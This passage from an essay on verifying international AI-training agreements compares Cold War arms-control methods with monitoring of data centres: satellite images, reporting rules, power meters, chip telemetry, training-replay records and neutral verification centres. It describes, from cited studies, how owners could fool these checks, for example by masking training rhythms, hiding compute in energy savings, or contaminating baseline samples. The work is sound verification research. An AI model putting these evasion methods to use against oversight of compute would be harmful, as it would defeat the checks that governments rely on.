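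Analysts would then use satellite images to test a declared figure, which is easier than estimating one from images alone. Something similar already happens with Colossus 2. Epoch AI's figure of 946 megawatts matches SpaceX's 830 plus the 14 percent, so it is largely the company's own number. The independent evidence is reasonably close to it. Analysts thought the cooling equipment could support about 850 megawatts, and they put the power supply at about 900.

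They are not close enough to catch moderate cheating. If the site had 20 percent more chips than declared, or 88,000 extra, it would need about 1,135 megawatts. An estimate at the low end of Epoch AI's past errors would be 874 megawatts, still below the declared figure. The 15,000 chips missing from the invented register described earlier would not stand out.

### What owners have had to report

Governments have already asked for some of this information at home. The European Union revised its Energy Efficiency Directive in 2023 to require annual reports from data centres, and reporting began in 2024. In the United States, President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI directed the Commerce Department to require reports on large computing clusters. President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025.

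| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to report | Data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power demand | Anyone with a networked cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training |
| What they reported | Location, floor area, installed power, energy and water use, waste heat, server and storage capacity, data traffic | Existence and location of each cluster, and its total computing power |
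| What stayed confidential | Figures for individual sites | Business information that companies gave in confidence |

The European threshold was much lower than the American one, which was about 50,000 H100s if one counts 8-bit operations, as Epoch AI does. The European threshold, 500 kilowatts, is enough for about 340 H100s at 1.454 kilowatts each, so the rule covered sites that no satellite would pick out. But it exempted data centres used only for defence or civil protection, and it did not require a list of AI chips.

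An analyst would want both sets of answers for each site, because power and computing capacity together indicate which chips the site could plausibly contain. Neither system gave them to a foreign government. The European Commission publishes totals, whereas under START I each side gave the other the exact sites and the public received a less detailed version. The European system would have to share each site's data with other governments before it could serve an arms agreement, though companies would already be used to filling in the forms.

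### Keeping equipment in view

The simplest measure to copy is the ban on concealment. Owners of declared data centres would promise not to cover cooling or power equipment in ways that impede monitoring. Analysts could then be more confident that they had counted all the cooling fans.

However, many owners already keep this equipment indoors for ordinary reasons. Water-cooled chillers generally go inside, and in hot countries substations often do too. A rule that exempted existing construction practices, as the 1972 agreements did, would change nothing at New Carlisle. If the rule banned only deliberate concealment, the parties could argue about roofs over chillers, as the Americans and Soviets did about shelters over Minuteman silos.

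An agreement could avoid this by letting the owner either leave the equipment in view or accept a power meter that the other side trusts. The owner could still cheat by installing more efficient chips behind the same fans, or by bringing in mobile coolers when no satellite was due.

### Telling buildings apart

An agreement on AI might not cover data centres that run websites and store files. Cooling is a fairly good way to distinguish these from AI data centres. At Horinger, Epoch AI found that the west and south zones had enough cooling for AI work and the north zone did not. Cooling resembles the functional differences that SALT II required on bombers because it limits what a building can do. A hall with cooling for 10 megawatts can't run 50 megawatts of chips for long.

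Analysts cannot tell from a data centre's cooling whether it trains models or only runs them for customers, since the same chips can do both. An owner could paint the roof blue on each data centre that only runs models, but like the fairing on the B-52G, the paint would only show what the owner claimed. Satellite images also cannot show who is renting the chips at a site such as Colossus 2, which three companies use.

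A type rule would get around the problem by counting every megawatt at a declared site as if it powered the best chips available. At the rate for Colossus 2, Horinger's 170 megawatts would count as about 200,000 H100 equivalents, although Epoch AI's estimate is 81,000. Huawei's chips do less computing per watt, so China would use up its allowance about two and a half times as fast as it should. China would have good reason to refuse the rule, or to insist on declaring chip types instead.

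### Switching off on request

The nearest thing to an open display would be a power-down. One side would name a declared data centre, and the owner would save its work and switch off the computers for, say, six hours. Satellites would check whether the fans had stopped and the buildings were cooling, while the grid operator supplied meter readings.

Switching off the declared halls would be most useful for finding computers in buildings declared for other uses. If fans kept turning beside a building listed as offices, the owner would have to explain why. It would also show that the owner could switch the site off, which would matter in an agreement to pause AI training.

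Owners of missiles limited displays because they feared attack. That objection is weaker for data centres, which don't move and often have public addresses. Cost is a bigger objection. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion. Spread over five years, that is about $4.9 million for each six-hour display, before counting the effect on customers who lose service. Seven displays a year would take less than half a percent of the site's time.

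The owner could cheat in several ways. Batteries and gas turbines, both of which Colossus 2 has, could keep some chips running while the grid meter read zero. Stored cold water could replace the fans for a while. The owner could also send the work to another data centre, and could resume work at the first one as soon as the display ended. A shutdown lasting months would be much easier to check, because batteries and water tanks would run out and satellites would have many chances to detect the fans turning.

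### Notice of construction

Owners could report a new data centre when digging begins, as START I required for silos, and give its coordinates, planned power and expected opening date. A large unreported building with a new substation would then be suspicious.

The notice would have to come early. At Colossus 2, crews began clearing land in late February 2025, and the first group of chips was apparently running by October, less than eight months later. The Federation of American Scientists considers 18 to 30 months normal from concept to opening.

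Colossus 2 also started beside an existing building. An owner who converts a warehouse may have little ground to clear, so notice of a new power connection would be more useful than notice of digging. Neither kind of notice would cover replacement chips. Replacing H100s with GB300s at a 946-megawatt site could raise its computing capacity by about 70 percent, and the site would look much the same from above.

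### Data centres that nobody listed

In early December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent chance that the true share was between 30 and 79 percent. Most of the rest is probably not secret, since Epoch AI concentrates on large, recent sites. An intelligence agency, with more satellites and staff, could probably find more. Still, Epoch AI's careful public search misses a lot of computing capacity, even though many owners announce their sites and publish permits.

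To find one Amazon site, Epoch AI's analysts started with news reports that the company was building in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched the county for cleared land, then compared the buildings with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could reliably find even very large data centres without some idea of where to look. Chinese missile silos were easier to find because few other things look like a silo in a desert.

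False alarms make secret data centres harder to find. Suppose a country has 50,000 large industrial buildings, 20 of which are secret data centres, and software finds 90 percent of the secret ones but wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It would flag 18 data centres and about 500 factories and warehouses, so only about 3.5 percent of the flagged buildings would be secret data centres.

If grid records show that only 2,500 of the buildings, including all 20 data centres, have a large enough power connection, the same software would flag 18 data centres and about 25 other buildings. Inspectors could reasonably visit all 43. But the country under suspicion controls the grid records. It could also give a secret site its own generators, though satellites might detect them.

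Small sites are harder to find. The 15,000 missing chips, if they were H100s, would need about 22 megawatts, or 31 with cooling. That is well under the 50 to 100 megawatts at which the Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images most useful, and the chips could fit in an ordinary industrial building. If they were split into a thousand groups of 15, each group would need about 22 kilowatts, as much as one street charger for electric cars. Satellites would not find groups that small, although chips so scattered would be much less useful for training a large model.

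An underground site would hide the fans, but crews would have to dig it, supply it with power and remove its heat. Intelligence agencies already have geophysical methods for detecting underground construction, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Warm water flowing into a river might show up in infrared images, but a small site on a large river would barely change the river's temperature.

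Some of the better clues come from sources on the ground. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the suppliers of data centres, which need many specialised parts besides chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) also proposes using customs data and energy monitoring, though it acknowledges that detecting smaller violations may need more precise measurements. Satellite analysts could at least use these methods to work out which county to search.

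An owner could also hide chips at a declared site. Baker considers secret rooms, which inspectors might find by comparing the building with its plans, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does at nuclear plants. Inspectors could also compare the building with satellite images taken before the roof went on, so they would not have to rely only on the owner's drawings.

Chips in storage use no power, so methods based on heat or electricity would not find them. But they can't train anything until someone plugs them in, and a large group of them would then need power and cooling. A stored missile gives less warning because it needs only a launcher.

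### Satellites in a treaty with many members

These checks would be safer if the parties promised not to interfere with one another's satellites, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1972. In their 2026 analysis, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari looked for such promises in an Uppsala University database of 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. All ten clauses against interference came from treaties between two parties, as did all seven bans on concealment. They concluded that protecting this kind of monitoring in a treaty among many states would be helpful, but also new.

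A rule against interfering with satellite monitoring would have precedents. Article XV of the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which 22 states signed, bars interference with national technical means and concealment that impedes verification. Article IV of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has never entered into force, also contains a non-interference rule. The database may leave these clauses out or classify them differently. The ten clauses it does include are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because many come from a series of agreements between Washington and Moscow, whose negotiators copied earlier wording.

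Still, such a promise is worth most to states with good satellites. If two countries that both have them sign a treaty, each side gets in return what it gives up. But in a treaty among fifty countries, most members would open their data centres to observation by a few powerful states and would have to trust those states' interpretation of secret images. Commercial images would help, because every member could buy them, and so would a shared team of analysts like the one at the IAEA.

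The treaties in the database also suggest a role for shared institutions, since 47.4 percent of agreements with many members used inspectors from an international body, compared with 4.9 percent of those between two parties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose such a body for AI, with continuous monitoring of power grids, chip exports and cloud services, and inspections where something looks wrong. Unusual computing activity would trigger some inspections automatically, so states would not have to accuse a country with a powerful ally, which they have been reluctant to do. But the trigger would have to be much more selective than the software in the example above, or most inspections would be at warehouses rather than data centres.

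## Which records could serve AI as telemetry served missiles?

Satellite images can show that a declared data centre is running, but not whether its chips are training a model or serving one to customers. Missile analysts had a similar problem with throw-weight, which they could not see in photographs, and used telemetry to assess it. An agreement that limited AI training would need comparable evidence of what the declared chips were doing.

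Missile tests were easier to monitor than AI training runs, because satellites detected every launch and the missile broadcast its measurements by radio. A training run takes place inside a building, and its measurements travel by cable to the owner's disks. The other side gets evidence only if the owner hands over records or allows an instrument on site.

| Record | What it shows | Secret most at risk |
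|---|---|---|
| Power readings | How busy the chips are, and often the rhythm of training | The pace of work, and outages |
| Network traffic volumes | Whether distant chips could be training one model together | How the owner organises its chips |
| Chip activity logs | How hard each part of a chip is working | The efficiency of the owner's methods |
| Training record with replayed steps | Which calculations produced a model | The data, the code and the model itself |

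### The power meter

When a large model is trained, the chips draw high power while they calculate, then less while they exchange results, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. A meter on the site's supply cable can detect this rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that tracks the rhythm even when it drifts. In simulated five-minute recordings, the software detected at least 96 percent of the training runs that nobody had tried to hide. It also raised a false alarm in 1 percent of recordings, which would mean about three a day at a continuously monitored site.

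The researchers then simulated eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only varying the amount of work greatly from step to step worked well. This hid up to 73 percent of the five-minute recordings, but over a full day the software still caught at least 87 percent of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. In small training experiments, the erratic schedule also needed between 1.9 and 3.7 times as much computation to get the same result. The figures are promising, but nobody has tested the detection method at a real data centre, and other machinery with a similar cycle would trigger false alarms.

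A meter is a much worse guide to how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that an Nvidia A100 chip used between 1.10 and 2.19 trillionths of a joule per operation, depending mainly on the numbers it was multiplying. An owner could do the declared work with numbers that require less energy and use the energy saved for hidden work. The researchers tried this and hid work equal to 41 percent of the chip's capacity without raising the energy total.

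They calculated that the most anyone could hide was 116 percent. The figure can exceed 100 because hidden work could use a simpler number format that the chip handles twice as fast. If inspectors could re-run the declared work and knew the chip's clock speed, the maximum would fall to 34 percent, but there is no practical way yet to check the clock speed. Lowering it to about 6 percent requires further assumptions, including one about what kind of work the owner is hiding.

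The readings are fairly easy to authenticate if the verifying side owns the meter and can protect it from tampering. A slow meter for the whole site reveals little about the models. A fast sensor beside a chip is more intrusive, because researchers have worked out a model's design from a chip's magnetic field.

### Traffic between chips

Chips that train a model together must exchange corrections to its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing chips into groups, for example of 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside.

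Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and each correction takes two bytes. The chips would have to exchange 200 gigabytes at every training step. Over an outside link limited to 10 megabytes a second, each exchange would take about five and a half hours. The same link could carry more than a million words of text a second, so the chips could still serve customers.

The limit would need only minor changes to existing equipment, and nobody would have to read the owner's code. Inspectors would have to visit to check for extra cables. The main weakness is that engineers keep finding ways to train with less communication. Compressing the corrections a hundredfold would cut the five and a half hours to 200 seconds.

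Traffic volumes do not show what the traffic contains. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would sit on every link between a data centre and the outside world and compute a short code, or fingerprint, from all the data passing through. The owner could later give the data to a separate cluster, which would replay the inputs and check that the outputs matched. The device would make it harder to send out the results of secret training, but would not prevent the training itself. Other measures would be needed to stop the owner from carrying the model out on a disk.

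Baker and colleagues would put recording devices closer to the chips and save random samples of the data itself. This would reveal more about the work, but also more of the owner's secrets. They think tapping the connection between a chip and its memory would be very difficult.

### Logs from the chips

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. The chips can supply more detail. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) describe software that recognised training about 98 percent of the time from nine standard readings, including temperature, memory use and power, taken once a second. This fell to 43 percent when the operator knew how the software worked and mixed a light form of training with other activity.

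More detailed logs are possible, but one existing tool for collecting them makes the work take 13 to 54 times as long. Standard readings add almost no overhead and contain no code, data or model parameters, though a competitor could learn from them how efficiently a company uses its chips.

Operators could falsify AI records because they control the software that reports them. Telemetry tapes exchanged under START I posed a similar problem, but analysts could compare the tapes with signals they had intercepted themselves. An outside power meter could provide a partial check on AI records, because a false log would have to agree with the meter at every moment. The meter would catch a careless forgery but could miss a careful one, because different kinds of computing can use the same amount of power.

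An outside sensor can also replace the log. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the current in a chip's power cable and distinguished training from other work with 97 percent accuracy. Such sensors work in the laboratory, but a large site would need thousands of them.

### Replaying part of a training run

The most revealing record would let someone repeat parts of the training. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes one designed to check claims in research papers. At every training step, the system stores fingerprints of the data and of the model before and after the step. Each entry depends on the previous one, so nobody can alter an old entry without creating a mismatch with the next. A program running beside the trainer replays a random sample of steps and compares the results.

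If the program replays 1 percent of the steps, a trainer who falsifies one step has a 99 percent chance of escaping detection, but one who falsifies 300 has about a 5 percent chance (0.99³⁰⁰).

For a model with 2 billion parameters, the system lengthened training by at most 19%. Zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a calculation is correct without revealing it, are much slower. Liu and Sharma cite a method that needs up to a second per step for a model 200 times smaller.

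Their system is practical for research, but a treaty would need stronger protection. It relies on a disguised program on the trainer's own computer, which the trainer is assumed to be unable to take apart or imitate, but a government might manage to do so. *SEDULity* (2025) also describes how attackers produced valid evidence for an earlier scheme with much less computation than honest training requires. The published record keeps the training method private, but whoever replays the steps needs the data, the code and the model.

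A perfect record of one run also cannot show whether other runs went unrecorded. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that data centres account for all their chips' time and show that too little unverified time remains for a violation.

A site with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can verify 97 percent of them, 2.16 million remain unverified. At half their top speed, H100s need about 280,000 chip-hours for 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, so the owner could break that limit seven times a month. A limit of 10²⁶ would be much easier to verify, because the owner would need 13 months of unverified chip-hours to reach it.

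### A data centre that neither side controls

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 paper by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a way to check such records without handing them to a rival. Simple devices in a data centre's network would produce "cryptographic commitments", short codes that fix what the data were without revealing them, and the owner would keep the data.

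Later, the owner would send the encrypted data to a neutral data centre that the two countries had built and secured together. Computers there would check the data against the codes, test whether the work had followed the rules, and release only the result. Under START I, by contrast, the other side received the telemetry tapes and could study them for as long as it liked.

The network devices would not need the most advanced chips, so the two countries could make them together in older factories. Security features already built into some AI chips could produce the codes instead. That option could start sooner, but nobody knows how well those features would withstand a determined government.

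Harack and colleagues deliberately assumed difficult conditions. In their scenario, companies can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, better methods quickly increase what a given number of chips can do, and armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, which a treaty may also have to cover. They think the network devices might take as little as several months to develop, and the whole system a few years of serious effort. They say rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified today.

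The estimate seems optimistic about the neutral data centre, because each government would have to trust the centre with its most valuable models, and a single hidden flaw could expose them all.

### A joint secretariat

In *Proving the Negative*, an article for the national security website War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) imagines a political agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let the other side monitor it. The agreement would not limit what either country could build. Companies would have to keep tamper-evident records, and a joint secretariat would receive narrowly defined reports of chip use, compare them with chip inventories, and request access if something looked wrong.

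The arrangement depends on both governments valuing a warning more than secrecy. Daley thinks this is plausible if neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. A government that was ahead and did expect this would have little reason to join.

He also worries about what analysts could learn from the reports. Even a series of simple statements that a laboratory had complied might reveal how often it ran experiments. A government that feared this would share less, the other side would become more suspicious and ask for more, and the first government would worry more about spying. He proposes "filterability", which means that the system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected side should be able to check what the secretariat collected and kept. He admits that nobody has shown this can work against a government.

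Harack and colleagues have a better answer to the risk of exposing data, because their neutral centre would release only a result. But Daley points out that the timing of those results could still reveal something. His account of why a government might refuse is more realistic, though he leaves most of the engineering questions unanswered.

Daley gives no date for a working system. He wants joint tests to begin before governments settle their negotiating positions, and to run in short cycles that they can revise. Scientists spent two decades preparing the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban, which he thinks is too long for AI. If such tests have to come first, the "few years" in the Oxford estimate may not start for some time.

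### Saying exactly what an owner may not withhold

An AI agreement that required "the records needed for verification" would invite the same dispute as SALT II's rule on encryption. It would do better to list the specific records, as START I listed the forbidden practices.

An agreement to share power readings would need exact wording. In the simulations, the meter had to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. An owner who supplied one-minute averages could truthfully claim to be sharing power data, but the averages would hide the rhythm of training. Batteries could also hide it by smoothing the supply, and owners may have a good reason to install them, because rapid swings in demand are a problem for the grid. Putting the meter between the batteries and the chips would probably be better than banning the batteries.

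The list would also go out of date faster than it did for missiles. Daley notes that models can now gain abilities by reasoning for longer when people use them, without another training run. The parties would need a quick way to add new kinds of record.

### Supplying the data to interpret the records

Sample recordings of permitted work would help interpret power readings, as the explanations provided under START I helped interpret telemetry tapes. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested this on one chip. He recorded the current while the chip was idle or running a model for users, then had software flag any readings that looked different. The software found all 188 periods of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

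The method depended on the quality of its samples. When Kimpson left out the idle recordings, the alarm was on almost constantly while the chip was idle, so an inspector would have noticed the mistake. Contaminated samples were more dangerous. When he added 18 five-second pieces of training to the 340 pieces of permitted work that set the alarm level, the software missed all of one hidden run and raised no extra alarms.

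Inspectors would not have caught this by running ordinary training themselves to see whether the alarm went off, because the software still flagged more than 99 percent of such training with those 18 pieces added. They would need test cases that resembled the cheating they feared, and they would need to watch the owner make the original recordings. They would also have to record on several days, because samples from one session often failed to match the same work on another day.

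This lesson from START I holds for AI, but with a weaker safeguard. American radar data could contradict a false explanation of a missile tape, but there may be no evidence from outside the building that could contradict an AI owner's samples.

### A quota of private runs

START I allowed exemptions for up to eleven missile tests a year, but these never covered the measurements needed to estimate throw-weight. Even if a country had hidden a whole test, it would still have had to build and deploy the missiles, and satellites might have seen them.

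The owner of a trained model can copy it like any other file, without a factory. Daley writes that a system provides "information, not a warning" if it detects a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model. If private runs could be any size, a single run could constitute the entire violation.

Limiting the size of each run would not be enough. Suppose an agreement banned training above 10²⁶ operations and allowed four private runs a year of up to 5 × 10²⁵ each. The second run could continue training the first run's model, and the two together would reach the limit. The quota would have to cap the total computation across all private runs, including those that continued a model from an earlier year.

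A private quota would also have to allow for imperfect accounting. At the site with 100,000 H100s, the 3 percent of chip time that inspectors could not verify would be about 9.2 × 10²⁵ operations a year. Adding a quota of only 2 × 10²⁵ would bring the total to 11.2 × 10²⁵, which is over the limit. If inspectors could verify 99 percent, the total would be about 5.1 × 10²⁵, and the quota might be tolerable. The quota would have to shrink as better training methods got more out of each operation.

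A safer exemption would cover the contents of a run but not its size. A defence ministry could keep its data, code and purpose secret while still declaring when a run started, which chips it used and how much computing it did. This would suit Daley's agreement, which is meant only to give warning. It would work less well for a ban, because inspectors would have to confirm the amount of computing without seeing the work, and they cannot do that with a power meter alone.
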